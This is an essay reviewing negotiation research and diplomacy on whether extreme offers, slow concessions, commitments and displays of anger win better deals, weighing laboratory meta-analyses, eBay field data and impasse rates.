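# Do hardline postures win better deals? Evidence from negotiation research and diplomacy

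## What counts as a hardline posture, and what counts as a better deal?

Negotiators take a hardline posture when they signal that they are unwilling to yield. They might open with an extreme demand, make few and small concessions, make threats, or refuse to discuss an issue at all. Economists, psychologists and scholars of diplomacy have argued since the 1950s about whether this wins better deals.

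The question also arises for artificial intelligence. Some researchers propose value bargaining, in which an AI that serves many people decides what to do by finding a compromise among their values. People have a reason to hold out if doing so gives their values more weight in that compromise.

### The basic terms

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept as little as $15,000. These figures are their reservation points, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. Any price between them leaves both parties better off than no sale, and this range is the bargaining zone, here $5,000 wide. The example extends one from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), so the prices are low by today's standards.

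A party's disagreement outcome is what it has if the talks fail. Here, the seller would have a standing offer of $15,000 from somebody else, and the buyer would keep renting. Reservation points depend mostly on disagreement outcomes. If the other offer rose to $18,000, the seller would no longer accept less than $18,000, and the bargaining zone would shrink to $2,000.

An impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal, is not always a mistake. If the seller had a rival offer of $21,000, there would be no bargaining zone, and both sides would be better off ending the talks. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, surveyed people about their most recent negotiation that had ended without agreement. In 17% of cases both sides had wanted the impasse, in 39% one side had forced it on the other, and in 44% neither had wanted it. Negotiators also sometimes make the opposite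 error, called agreement bias, by accepting a deal that is worse than their alternative.

So far the buyer and seller have argued only about price, which makes the negotiation distributive: every dollar one gains, the other loses. Suppose the seller also badly wants to stay until August, which the buyer hardly minds, and the buyer wants furniture that the seller would otherwise have to pay to remove. The negotiation is now integrative, meaning that the parties rank several issues differently and can both benefit by trading across them. Schelling set integrative bargaining aside and wrote about the distributive kind. His argument for firmness therefore does not cover what a buyer loses by refusing to discuss anything except his price and never learning that the seller would have to pay to remove the furniture.

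### Four things people call hardline

*The price is right*, an In-Mind article on the psychology of price negotiations, lists four marks of a hard line: an extreme opening proposal, few concessions, small concessions, and little movement at the start. These marks describe two habits, making extreme demands and conceding slowly, and a negotiator can have one without the other. A buyer might open at an extreme $12,000 but climb to $17,000 within the hour. Another might open at a reasonable $16,000 and then raise his offer by only $50 a week.

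Threats and commitments are different again, because they concern what the buyer will do if the seller refuses. "I withdraw on Friday" is a threat. A commitment is a step that makes it hard or impossible to retreat from a stated demand. The buyer makes one if he also ensures that he cannot come back on Monday.

Finally, a buyer may offer only $16,000 because the house really is worth no more than that to him. He may say exactly what a bluffing buyer says, and an onlooker may be unable to tell them apart, but he has extreme preferences rather than a hardline posture. The difference matters when measuring results. At a price of $16,000, the bluffer gains $4,000, while the sincere buyer gains nothing and would lose nothing if the sale fell through. The sincere buyer may also be more convincing. Schelling observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more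 likely to get it "if his eyes are bloodshot", and that a calculating negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

Posture also differs from power, by which negotiation researchers usually mean good alternatives. A seller with a firm rival offer of $18,500 can politely refuse $18,000 and lose nothing, while a seller with no other offer can make angry demands but will be left with an unsold house if the buyer leaves. In practice, power and a hard posture tend to occur together. According to In-Mind, people with an attractive alternative negotiate harder and end up with more. A comparison of tough and gentle negotiators that ignores their alternatives will therefore attribute to toughness some of the gains that came from having better alternatives. Schweinsberg and colleagues describe an experiment that varied posture and power separately. It found that negotiators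 who had little power but acted dominantly reached more impasses, especially when the other side had an alternative.

### Schelling's argument for tying one's own hands

The best-known theoretical case for a hard line comes from Schelling's essay, reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He began with a puzzle that arises when both parties know the bargaining zone. At any price inside it, at least one of them would give way rather than lose the deal, and the other knows this. A buyer can announce that $16,000 is his limit, but a seller who knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer has no reason to believe him.

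Schelling's solution was for the buyer to make the claim true by placing a binding bet with a third party that he would forfeit $5,000 if he paid more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. The seller, knowing this, would have to choose between $16,000 and her other offer of $15,000, and would take the $16,000. By giving up his freedom to pay more, the buyer would have lowered his own reservation point and left the last decision to her.

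Real negotiators seldom place such bets, but they can bind themselves in other ways. A company can send an agent who has no authority to go above a fixed price and whose directors will not meet again for months. Before wage talks, union leaders can stir up their members so much that the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted less than $2 an hour. A government can make public statements that would make any later concession look like appeasement. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that he hit on the idea in graduate school and then saw it used continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. In the later edition of the book, Schelling (1980) argued against the usual advice to give one's negotiator full flexibility, because a negotiator's power often comes from being visibly unable to concede.

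The argument holds only if the seller sees and understands the commitment, the buyer cannot undo it, the demand falls inside the bargaining zone, and the seller does not refuse out of anger. Schelling pointed out that even if the buyer cannot undo the commitment, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

Above all, the seller must not have committed herself already. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where each offer binds its writer as soon as it is signed. The buyer signs for $16,000 and the seller signs for $19,000 before either letter arrives. There is no sale, although any price between $15,000 and $20,000 would have suited both.

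To put numbers on this danger, suppose that two flexible parties in the house example would split the difference at $17,500.

| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits to $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer stays flexible** | Each gains $2,500 | Buyer gains $1,000, seller $4,000 |
| **Buyer commits to $16,000** | Buyer gains $4,000, seller $1,000 | No sale, and neither gains |

The buyer does better to commit if he is sure that the seller will stay flexible, and to stay flexible and take his $1,000 if he is sure that she will commit. When he is unsure, committing gives him the higher average gain only if the chance that she commits is below 60%. Since the seller faces the same sums, one possible equilibrium (a state in which neither can gain by changing course alone) has each party committing 60% of the time. The sale then fails in 36% of cases, and each party gains $1,600 on average, compared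 with $2,500 each if both stayed flexible.

Later theorists relaxed the assumption that a committed party can never retreat. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models parties who can back down but suffer a penalty for it, and how firmly they can hold depends on the demands they have made. Bargaining ends either in immediate agreement on compatible demands or, after a delay, in concessions that incur the penalty. The size of a demand may matter because the other side loses least by refusing the greediest ones. In the house example, a seller who faces a final offer of $15,010 gives up only $10 by refusing.

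In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) ran a laboratory version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders could commit in advance to reject certain proposals. They exploited this power, but less than theory predicted.

Some critics reject Schelling's whole approach to bargaining. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that his work is too bound to microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook, and that it misrepresents the dealings over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as illustrations. This criticism weakens his historical examples more than his logic. His house-sale example works as he described if his conditions hold, but we need evidence to know how often they hold in practice.

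### Three yardsticks for a better deal

"Better" can mean better terms in the deals a negotiator reaches, and most research uses this measure. For example, *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of distributive bargaining and found that hard lines led to better economic results, while soft lines led to better feelings between the parties.

Another measure is the chance of reaching a deal at all, which is often low outside the laboratory. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended in an impasse. Many of these failures wasted a possible gain. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) estimated that for the median eBay product, 37% of negotiations break down even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

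Expected value combines the terms, the chance of a deal and the cost of failure in one figure, where *p* is the chance of a deal:

expected value = *p* × value of the deal + (1 − *p*) × value of disagreement

In an example with invented numbers, a soft posture brings a deal worth 50 with probability 0.95, and a hard posture brings one worth 60 with probability 0.80.

| Posture | Value of the deal | Chance of a deal | Expected value if disagreement is worth 0 | Expected value if disagreement is worth −50 |
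|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 45 |
| Hard | 60 | 0.80 | 48 | 38 |

With the same terms and odds, the better posture depends on how the parties fare if talks fail. If failure leaves them where they started, the hard posture does slightly better. If failure hurts them, as a strike or a war does, the soft posture does clearly better. With these numbers the two break even when disagreement is worth about −3.3, so even mild harm from failure favours the soft posture. A good alternative to a deal favours the hard posture, which leads by 52 to 48.5 if disagreement is worth 20.

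Real sellers also face this trade-off between price and the chance of a sale. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that a round asking price signals that the seller will give way. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. At the midpoints of these ranges, and assuming sale prices fall as much as offers, a seller who places no value on an unsold item does about 8% better on average by signalling softness. The firmer listing is better for her if she values the unsold item at more than 40% of the price that listing would bring.

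### How missing impasses flatter toughness

If an experimenter tested the two invented postures above and averaged only the deals, hard negotiators would score 60 and soft ones 50, a lead of 10 points. Counting each impasse as 0 would cut that lead to half a point, and counting it as −50 would put the hard negotiators 7 points behind.

Negotiation studies often leave out impasses. Schweinsberg and colleagues coded 1,015 studies and found that 585 did not mention impasses in their results, while another 98 excluded them from the analysis. Experimenters also often prevent impasses. In the studies that Hüffmeier and colleagues pooled, nearly two thirds of the effects came from experiments that paid participants only if they reached agreement. Some popular exercises have bargaining zones far wider than the roughly 5% estimated for car purchases, which leaves negotiators plenty of room to be greedy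 without losing the deal. Small changes in the instructions matter too. In one experiment with American and Taiwanese negotiators, 29% of the negotiations ended in impasse. In the next study, the researchers told participants that their goal was to negotiate an agreement, and 1.15% ended in impasse.

Dropping impasses also distorts comparisons of price, as the house example shows. Suppose half of all sellers would take $15,000 and half would take no less than $18,000. A soft buyer pays the first group $16,500 and the second $18,500, an average of $17,500. A hard buyer insists on $16,000, which the first group accepts and the second refuses. Toughness saves $500 against the same seller, but a comparison of completed sales would show a saving of $1,500, because the hard buyer's completed sales include none of the expensive sellers. Across all sellers, the hard buyer gains $2,000 on average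 and the soft buyer $2,500.

This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the observed cases are not a random sample. Schweinsberg and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often each group reached an impasse, the average deal excluding impasses, and the average with each impasse counted as the value of the negotiator's alternative to a deal, if the exercise specifies one. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, where the experimenter assigns the postures and knows the alternatives.

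In politics and business, people choose when to be tough. A government that makes threats only when it expects its opponent to give in will have a high success rate, which will overstate what a threat would achieve in an ordinary dispute. The success rate can also understate the effect of threats if governments save them for stubborn opponents who have resisted milder measures.

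## Do extreme offers and small concessions win more in the laboratory?

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection effect because the experimenter decides who will be tough. In a typical experiment, two students play the buyer and seller of a car or a factory. Each gets a sheet showing their own reservation point or, if there are several issues, how many points each possible outcome is worth to them. Usually neither sees the other's sheet. They exchange offers until they agree or give up. Often one negotiator is an assistant or a computer program following a script that fixes the opening offer and the size of each concession. The experimenter can then change one line of the script and compare the results.

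*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of opening offers back to a 1967 experiment by Chertkoff and Conley. The experiment compared openings of $2,500 and $2,000 in a sample of 240. The more extreme opening led to a better final price, with an effect size (g) of 0.92. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages in units of their standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

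A negotiator can open at an extreme and still concede generously, so some experimenters varied the two separately. In 1974 Yukl combined openings of $2,300, $2,600 and $2,800 with either small or large later concessions. The $2,800 opening produced a better final price than the $2,300 one, by 2.20 standard deviations when small concessions followed and by 2.69 when large ones did. In these tiny samples, 20 for each comparison, the extreme opening helped even when the negotiator made large concessions.

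Hüffmeier and colleagues grouped extreme offers and small concessions together as hardline strategies. They found that hard lines bring more money and soft lines bring better relations, based on 135 effects on economic results and only 30 on feelings. They drew their predictions about when each approach works best from two theories. According to level-of-aspiration theory, a bargainer who meets a tough opponent lowers her hopes and settles for less. According to the theory of graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, which grew out of the Cold War arms race, a bargainer who makes small concessions encourages the other side to concede in return.

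Hardliners gained most when the two sides could see each other, when the opponent was male, when the experimenter had told negotiators to maximise their own results, and when they knew the bargaining zone. A buyer who knows that the seller will take $15,000, for example, can insist on $15,500 with little fear of losing the house. The benefit of visual contact is harder to explain, because facial expressions can expose a bluff as well as support one. Softliners did best when they accurately matched the other side's concessions rather than simply being generous.

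Hüffmeier and colleagues expected soft bargaining to win when impasses were likely and costly, but it did not. This suggests that even the risk of a costly breakdown is no reason to be soft, unless the result only reflects the habit of leaving impasses out of the analysis. It is safer to measure impasses separately from deals, as Petrowsky and colleagues did.

### What an ambitious first offer gains and loses

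Petrowsky and colleagues pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They distinguished between going first and going first with an ambitious demand.

| What the studies compared | Outcome | Effect (g) | Number of effects | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first or second | Value of the agreement | 0.42 | 80 | 28 |
| Higher or lower first offers that negotiators chose themselves | Value of the agreement | 1.56 | 53 | 34 |
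| Ambitious or moderate first offers that the experimenter chose | Value of the agreement | 1.14 | 187 | 38 |
| Ambitious or moderate first offers | Chance of a deal | −0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| Ambitious or moderate first offers | Recipient's subjective value | −0.40 | 41 | 15 |

Subjective value covers how people feel about the outcome, the process and the other party. The effect size of 1.14 is the best evidence that ambition itself raises the value of an agreement, because it comes from negotiators who did not choose their own first offers. Negotiators who do choose may open high for reasons that would have won them a good deal anyway, such as a strong alternative. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.14 means the average ambitious opener did better than about 87% of moderate ones.

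That number depends heavily on how extreme the experimenters made the ambitious offers. Petrowsky and colleagues estimated that each extra 1% of difference between the two opening offers adds 0.045 to the effect. Openings of $1,100 and $1,000 should therefore produce an effect of about 0.45, and reaching 1.14 would take a gap of about 25%. A large g also doesn't necessarily mean a large sum of money. In one of the house-price scenarios in the pool, opening offers of $350,200 and $150,200 produced an effect of 17, presumably because participants who saw the same opening made very similar counteroffers.

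Those participants only made a counteroffer, and the experiment stopped there. Petrowsky and colleagues counted these counteroffers as agreement value, alongside actual deals. They justified this by showing that the effects on counteroffers and on final agreements did not differ significantly. Results also varied widely between settings. The researchers expected 80% of the true effects of ambition to fall between −0.12 and 2.40, so ambition may gain nothing in some situations.

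The evidence on lost deals is much thinner. The average effect of −0.42 comes from 13 effects that vary widely. Three come from a study that compared almost identical prices, such as $325,499 and $324,599. These effects were close to zero, as one would expect when the higher price is less than 0.3% above the lower one. The other ten average about −0.50 when weighted equally. The largest, −1.09, comes from a 2012 experiment led by Martin Schweinsberg in which one opening offer, £280, was double the other. So −0.42 may understate how many deals an extreme demand would lose.

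In Bateman's 1980 experiment, an opening of $7.00 brought better agreements than one of $6.70 (an effect of 1.49) but also more impasses (an effect of −0.73).

### How many deals does an effect of −0.42 lose?

An effect size is an awkward way to describe something that either happens or does not. A standard formula converts it into a ratio of odds, where the odds of a deal are the chance of a deal divided by the chance of an impasse:

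odds ratio = exp(g × π/√3)

For g = −0.42, the odds ratio is about 0.47, so an ambitious opening roughly halves the odds of a deal. If nine in ten negotiations would have succeeded with a moderate offer, the odds fall from 9:1 to about 4.2:1, which is a deal rate of 81%. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.73 to −0.11, so the deal rate could be from 71% to 88%.

The same effect does more damage when deals are harder to reach. The last column below shows how much more the ambitious negotiator must gain from each completed deal to break even on average, if an impasse is worth nothing.

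| Deal rate with a moderate offer | Deal rate with an ambitious offer | Extra gain per deal needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 11% |
| 70% | 52% | 34% |
| 50% | 32% | 57% |

These are illustrations, since nobody has shown that one effect size applies at every deal rate.

### How much of the gain is publication bias?

Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so pooling published studies can exaggerate the effect. Petrowsky and colleagues checked for this publication bias using seven methods, which gave conflicting results.

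One test for bias found more statistically significant results in the studies of ambitious offers than would be expected without bias. Another method, which models the chance that a non-significant result is published, detected no bias in the same studies. Averaging 36 statistical models that make different assumptions about bias cut the effect of ambition from 1.14 to 0.56 (95% interval −0.02 to 1.19), so the corrected effect was not quite significant. A further correction, PET-PEESE, uses the tendency of small studies to report larger effects when bias is present. It reduced the effect to 0.32, which was still significant, but the method can mislead when results vary as much as they do here.

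The evidence is weaker for the advice to make the first offer. Corrected estimates of the advantage of simply moving first ranged from −0.13 to 0.32, so there may be no advantage on average. Any advantage may also disappear with practice. In a 2001 study by Sterbenz and Phillips, it shrank from 0.35 in the first of eight bargaining sessions to zero in the last. Cotter and Henley found in 2008 that first movers did slightly better in the first of ten negotiations and slightly worse in the other nine.

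Only one of 14 tests found any bias in the results on impasses and hurt feelings. The tests for impasses covered only seven studies, so they could easily have missed it. Still, the corrections shrink the estimated benefit of ambitious offers and give no reason to shrink the estimated harm. A negotiator who relied on the uncorrected averages would probably overrate extreme offers.

### What happened when the seller refused to move

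Only six of the 90 studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Petrowsky and colleagues therefore added two preregistered experiments with 2,121 Americans recruited online to play buyers.

In the first experiment, 1,052 participants bargained over a pharmaceutical plant for which they could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Participants estimated the chance of an impasse and rated how good a basis the offer was for a relationship. They then made up to four counteroffers, and the seller rejected any below the opening price. In the second experiment, 1,069 participants negotiated several terms for the purchase of a café and needed at least 6,300 points from the deal.

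In both experiments, higher opening offers drew higher counteroffers but made buyers expect more impasses and think worse of the relationship. The opening offer explained 32% of the variation in final counteroffers for the plant and 18% for the café.

However, a final counteroffer is not an agreed price. A buyer who faced a demand for $36 million could offer his full $25 million and still not get the plant. Three of the four openings were above the buyer's limit, so buyers who respected that limit could not reach a deal with this seller at those prices. In a real negotiation, a seller who opened at $36 million could come down and accept the improved counteroffer. The experiments support opening high, but a seller who followed the script exactly would have sold the plant only at $21 million, except to buyers who ignored their instructions.

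### Anchoring, power and anger

The usual explanation for the effect of a first offer is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. If the seller of the house opens at $24,000, a buyer who had planned to start at $14,000 might offer $16,000 instead, although he has learned nothing new about the house.

Psychologists have two main accounts of why this happens. In one, the buyer works down from $24,000 and stops too early, at the first figure that seems plausible. In the other, the high price makes him think of features that would justify it, such as a large garden or oak floors, and these make the house seem worth more. A high demand may also work without anchoring, by suggesting that the seller is confident and has other buyers.

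Few researchers have measured these processes directly. Petrowsky and colleagues did so with questionnaires after the last counteroffer, and both measures moved in the opposite direction from what anchoring predicts. Buyers who received higher demands reported thinking less about the plant's benefits and feeling less reluctant to move away from the seller's figure. In their abstract, the researchers nonetheless credit the second account with driving counteroffers. Buyers who thought more about the plant's benefits did offer more, but extreme demands reduced that thinking.

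People may be unable to report an unconscious process, but the researchers point out that this should produce no relationship rather than a reversed one. They suggest that buyers may have been too annoyed to dwell on the plant's good points. Anchoring remains a fair description of how the counteroffers moved, but these experiments do not show the mental process behind them. The seller's apparent power is a better-supported explanation, at least where price was the only issue. It accounted for 44% of the explained variation in final counteroffers for the plant, but only 12% for the café.

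Anger was the best predictor of how likely buyers thought a deal was, accounting for 42% of the explained variation for the plant and 52% for the café. Buyers answered the questions about anger after predicting the chance of an impasse, so it is unclear whether the anger came before the prediction.

Other evidence suggests that people will give up money to punish a greedy offer. *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* (Send and Serena, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Engler and Page in which one player proposed how to share a sum and the other could accept or make a counteroffer. If the proposer refused the counteroffer, both got nothing. In a substantial number of cases, the second player offered the proposer less than he believed the proposer would accept.

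### Why toughness gains less when there are several issues

When a negotiation covers several issues, refusing to move can hurt the hardliner as well as the other side. In the house example, suppose that staying until August is worth $800 to the seller and costs the buyer $100, and that the furniture is worth $500 to the buyer and would cost the seller $200 to remove. If they agree that the seller will stay until August and leave the furniture, they create $1,400 of value that they would miss by bargaining over price alone.

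If the two split everything evenly, each gains $3,200, of which $2,500 comes from the price. If the buyer instead refuses to discuss anything except price and wins a further $500 by doing so, he gains $3,000 and the seller $2,000. He gets a better price, but his total gain is $200 less than if they had traded on the other issues too.

Petrowsky and colleagues found that first offers mattered less in complicated negotiations. Across all their measures of agreement value, the average effect was 1.17 with one issue, 0.35 with two, and 0.71 with three or more. The difference was significant, though only five studies had two issues. For ambitious offers, the effect fell from 1.19 with one issue to 0.68 with three or more, but the second figure comes from only three studies. Negotiators who opened ambitiously could still expect a larger share. All the studies of impasses involved a single issue,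 so it is unknown whether extreme offers cause impasses as often in complex negotiations as in simple ones.

Opening offers can also reveal too much. If a job candidate's first proposal shows that she wants to work in the city the recruiter also prefers, the recruiter can pretend to be reluctant and ask for a lower salary in exchange. In experiments by Loschelder and colleagues in 2016, first movers whose offers gave away their priorities did much worse than second movers, with effects of −1.58 among self-interested negotiators in one experiment and −1.24 in another. First movers whose offers revealed nothing useful did better than second movers, with effects of 0.66 and 0.90.

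Negotiators can still aim high. In *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner pooled experiments on negotiators' goals and found that people with harder goals won more for themselves, whether or not the parties could gain by trading across issues. But a negotiator can have a hard goal without taking a hardline posture. The buyer can be determined to gain $3,000 and still be flexible about whether it comes from the price, the furniture or the moving date.

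In *Influence of Social Motives on Integrative Negotiation*, De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon (2000) pooled 28 studies that compared selfish negotiators with those who also cared about their counterpart's result. The caring negotiators solved more problems together and reached agreements with a higher joint value, but only when they were also unwilling to give ground easily, or when the studies did not establish whether they were. Considerate negotiators who yield easily may settle for the first compromise that looks fair and miss a better trade, while firm and selfish ones spend their effort fighting over shares. In the house example, the couple's best chance of finding the $1,400 is for both to hold out for a good result and to care how the other fares.

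### Do sellers who hold firm do better on eBay?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial settings. Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises. In addition, 357 came from one-off encounters, where nobody had to face an offended counterpart again. Most participants were from Western countries.

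Bargaining on eBay provides a test with real goods and money. In the site's Best Offer format, a seller lists an item at a price and a buyer may propose a lower one. When eBay collected the data, each side could make up to three offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied more than 25 million listings that drew offers. In the version published in 2020, they report that one third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, while most ended in disagreement or a delayed deal.

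Some of the results favour firmness. Experienced buyers paid less, experienced sellers received more, and both conceded less. Patient buyers, identified by their choice of shipping speed, also paid less. But experienced traders probably know more about what an item is worth and when to stop, so their better prices may not come from conceding less.

Other results favour moderation. Sellers who ended the talks after several rounds had usually hardly moved from the listed price. Backus and colleagues also found that people were especially likely to accept an offer halfway between the two previous ones. If a seller asks $100 and a buyer offers $60, the buyer may be more likely to accept a reply of $80 than a slightly lower price, even though the lower price would save him money. An extreme opening can shift the midpoint in a negotiator's favour, but he benefits only if he then agrees to settle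 there.

Send and Serena used the same data to study sellers who refused to concede. A seller might ask for $90, receive an offer of $70, and ask for $90 again. Sellers did this in about 88,000 (1.3%) of the 6.7 million exchanges in which they made a counteroffer. These exchanges were less likely to end in a sale, and the final price was not significantly different.

This is only a correlation. Sellers were also more likely to repeat their price when they had listed the item cheaply compared with similar goods, so some may have had no room to lower it. That could also explain why refusing to move brought no visible gain, since Send and Serena measured final prices against those of similar goods, a comparison they had for only about 157,000 completed sales. Their result does not prove that a given seller would lose by standing firm, but it does not show the large price advantage that hardliners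 have in the laboratory.

Even if that advantage did carry over, it might not make up for the lost agreements. In Send and Serena's sample, 32% of exchanges ended in agreement. An effect of −0.42 would cut this to about 18%, so a seller would need to gain 78% more from each sale to compensate. The loss is smaller for a seller who can wait for another buyer, which is easier on eBay than in a wage dispute.

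Sellers were most likely to repeat their price when a buyer offered close to zero or close to the full asking price, and least likely when the offer was in between. A very low offer may seem insulting, and a very high one may suggest that the buyer will pay in full. Green and Plunkett, whose work Send and Serena describe, trained computer programs to bargain on the same data by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that its choices bring. They found a simple, nearly optimal strategy for buyers, which was to make a fairly ambitious opening offer of two thirds of the asking price and then accept whatever the seller asked next.

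Some negotiations on eBay may fail less because of posture than because strangers can tell each other little through a price. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not mobile users, attach a message to an offer. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect by comparing the two groups. Among people who wrote messages because the option was available, breakdowns fell by 14%. People took up messaging at once, but the improvement came gradually, which the researchers attribute to repeat users learning what to write.

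## Do anger, threats and commitments extract concessions?

A buyer who complains angrily about the seller's price may seem closer to walking out than one who makes the same offer but seems delighted with the price. Experimenters study such signals by keeping the offers the same and changing only the words or facial expressions that accompany them.

### Why people concede to an angry opponent

Van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, describes experiments he ran with De Dreu and Manstead. In the first, 128 Amsterdam students played sellers of mobile phones and negotiated by computer over the price, the warranty and the service contract. The buyer was a program that made the same six offers to everyone. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the students saw a note about what the buyer planned to offer next. In some notes the buyer added that the seller's offer had made him "really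 angry", in others he added that he was happy with it, and in the rest he mentioned no emotion. The students believed that the buyer did not know they could read his notes, so they had little reason to suspect he was faking the emotion.

Van Kleef tested whether sellers facing an angry buyer would become angry themselves and resist conceding, or reason strategically that the deal was in danger and concede to save it. The sellers did become angrier, but they still conceded more. Out of a possible 760 points, they lowered their demands by an average of 210 for the angry buyer, 173 for the unemotional one and 122 for the happy one.

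Compared with showing no emotion, anger gained the buyer 37 points and happiness lost him 51. More than half of the gap between the angry and happy buyers therefore came from seeming pleased, which a negotiator can avoid without showing anger.

In the second experiment, with 103 students, van Kleef also varied how much the buyer conceded. Afterwards the sellers estimated the buyer's reservation point on a scale from 1 to 15, with higher numbers meaning that the buyer needed better terms.

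| Buyer's concessions | Estimated reservation point, angry buyer | Estimated reservation point, happy buyer | Points conceded to angry buyer | Points conceded to happy buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8.98 | 7.17 | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 8.38 | 8.06 | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 7.50 | 7.38 | 208 | 166 |

When the buyer conceded little, anger made sellers think his limit was almost two steps tougher, equivalent to about $9 on the price of a phone. This change in their estimates of his limit accounted for about 40% of the effect of anger on concessions in that group. When the buyer conceded a lot, anger made no significant difference, presumably because the sellers already expected a deal.

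Conceding little did not by itself draw larger concessions from the seller. Averaged over the two moods, sellers gave up about 157 points to a buyer who conceded little and 187 to one who conceded a lot, but the difference was not statistically significant. A buyer who conceded little but seemed happy did worst. These averages are rough because only about 15 students were in each combination of mood and concession size.

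Neither experiment shows whether anger makes a deal more or less likely. Van Kleef stopped the first one after six rounds, when the sellers were still asking for an average of 462 points and the buyer's offer was worth 285 to them. He also left out the ten students who had settled earlier, although including them did not change the pattern. The gap had narrowed faster with the angry buyer, but it is unclear how many sellers would have agreed to a deal. The students also had a good reason to concede, because only those who reached an agreement could enter a lottery for about $40.

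### When does anger work?

Researchers have repeatedly found that people concede to angry opponents. Jang and Bottom accept this in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, but they doubt that anger is a good tactic. They draw on Adam and Brett's 2015 review of 142 studies.

Anger works mainly on people who cannot easily walk away. Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006) tested this in *Get mad and get more than even*, using a written scenario and face-to-face negotiations between pairs. In both, people conceded more to an angry negotiator only if they had poor alternatives. In the house example, a seller with a firm rival offer of $18,500 has no reason to care that a buyer is furious about paying more than $17,000. If she has no other offer, she may worry that his anger means he is about to leave.

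For anger to win concessions, the target must also see it as acceptable. ScienceBlog describes experiments by Hajo Adam and his colleagues in which Asian and Asian American participants made smaller concessions to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. When the researchers told them that expressing anger was acceptable during the study, they conceded more to an angry opponent. European Americans were less likely to concede when told that it was unacceptable. The groups may therefore differ in their norms about when people may show anger, rather than in some fixed response to it.

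In research described in Neuroscience News' *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays*, moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger because it made the negotiator seem tough. Intense anger won less than moderate anger because it seemed inappropriate, and it did the most damage to how people felt about the relationship.

### Does faked anger work?

In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef compared surface acting, in which a negotiator shows anger he doesn't feel, with deep acting, in which he works himself up until he is angry.

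Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* describes one experiment in which 140 undergraduates watched a 90-second video of a student responding to an advertisement for a used car. The seller wanted $3,500 and the student offered $2,400. In one version, the actor playing the student showed no emotion. In another, he glared and clenched his jaw but felt no anger. In the third, he recalled something that had made him angry and used the feeling in the scene. The undergraduates then named the price they would ask him to pay.

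Negotiators asked for the most when their counterpart was obviously pretending to be angry and the least when he was really angry. Côté and colleagues traced the higher demands to distrust of him and the lower ones to the impression that he was tough. Faked anger also raised the other side's demands in a face-to-face negotiation.

Both angry performances were deliberate, and the anger that worked was unrelated to the car. The result depended on whether the display was convincing. Van Kleef's angry notes fit this explanation, since the students thought they were reading a buyer's private feelings.

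It is less certain how often an ordinary negotiator could fool people. Hideg and Van Kleef's *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (2017) cites research showing that people can reliably identify inauthentic emotions. Marwan Sinaceur, interviewed in INSEAD Knowledge's *Madness and the Delicate Art of Exercising Power in Negotiating*, says that people overestimate their ability to spot a fake. Both claims may be true if people spot fakes more often than chance would predict but less often than they think.

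Anger can win concessions even when negotiators show it on request. In the face-to-face experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens, negotiators who followed the experimenters' advice to show anger won concessions from people with poor alternatives. But Jang and Bottom found no such gain when both sides were real people bargaining for cash.

In their experiment, 66 pairs negotiated the sale of a software package by instant message. Each side could earn up to $11.50 from the deal. The researchers told some buyers to express anger and others to stay neutral, and offered them up to $2.50 more if the seller noticed the assigned emotion. The two groups' average results differed by only 37 points, or about 4 cents. Just two pairs failed to agree, and both had a buyer told to express anger.

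Each seller would have received only $1 if the talks had failed, so good alternatives cannot explain why the sellers held firm. Jang and Bottom suggest that they did so because real money was at stake. Students who negotiate for course credit can end an unpleasant exchange by giving up worthless points, but they lose money by doing this when they negotiate for cash. Only 6% of the studies in Adam and Brett's review tied payment directly to the bargaining result, and 85% used an actor or a computer program as one of the negotiators.

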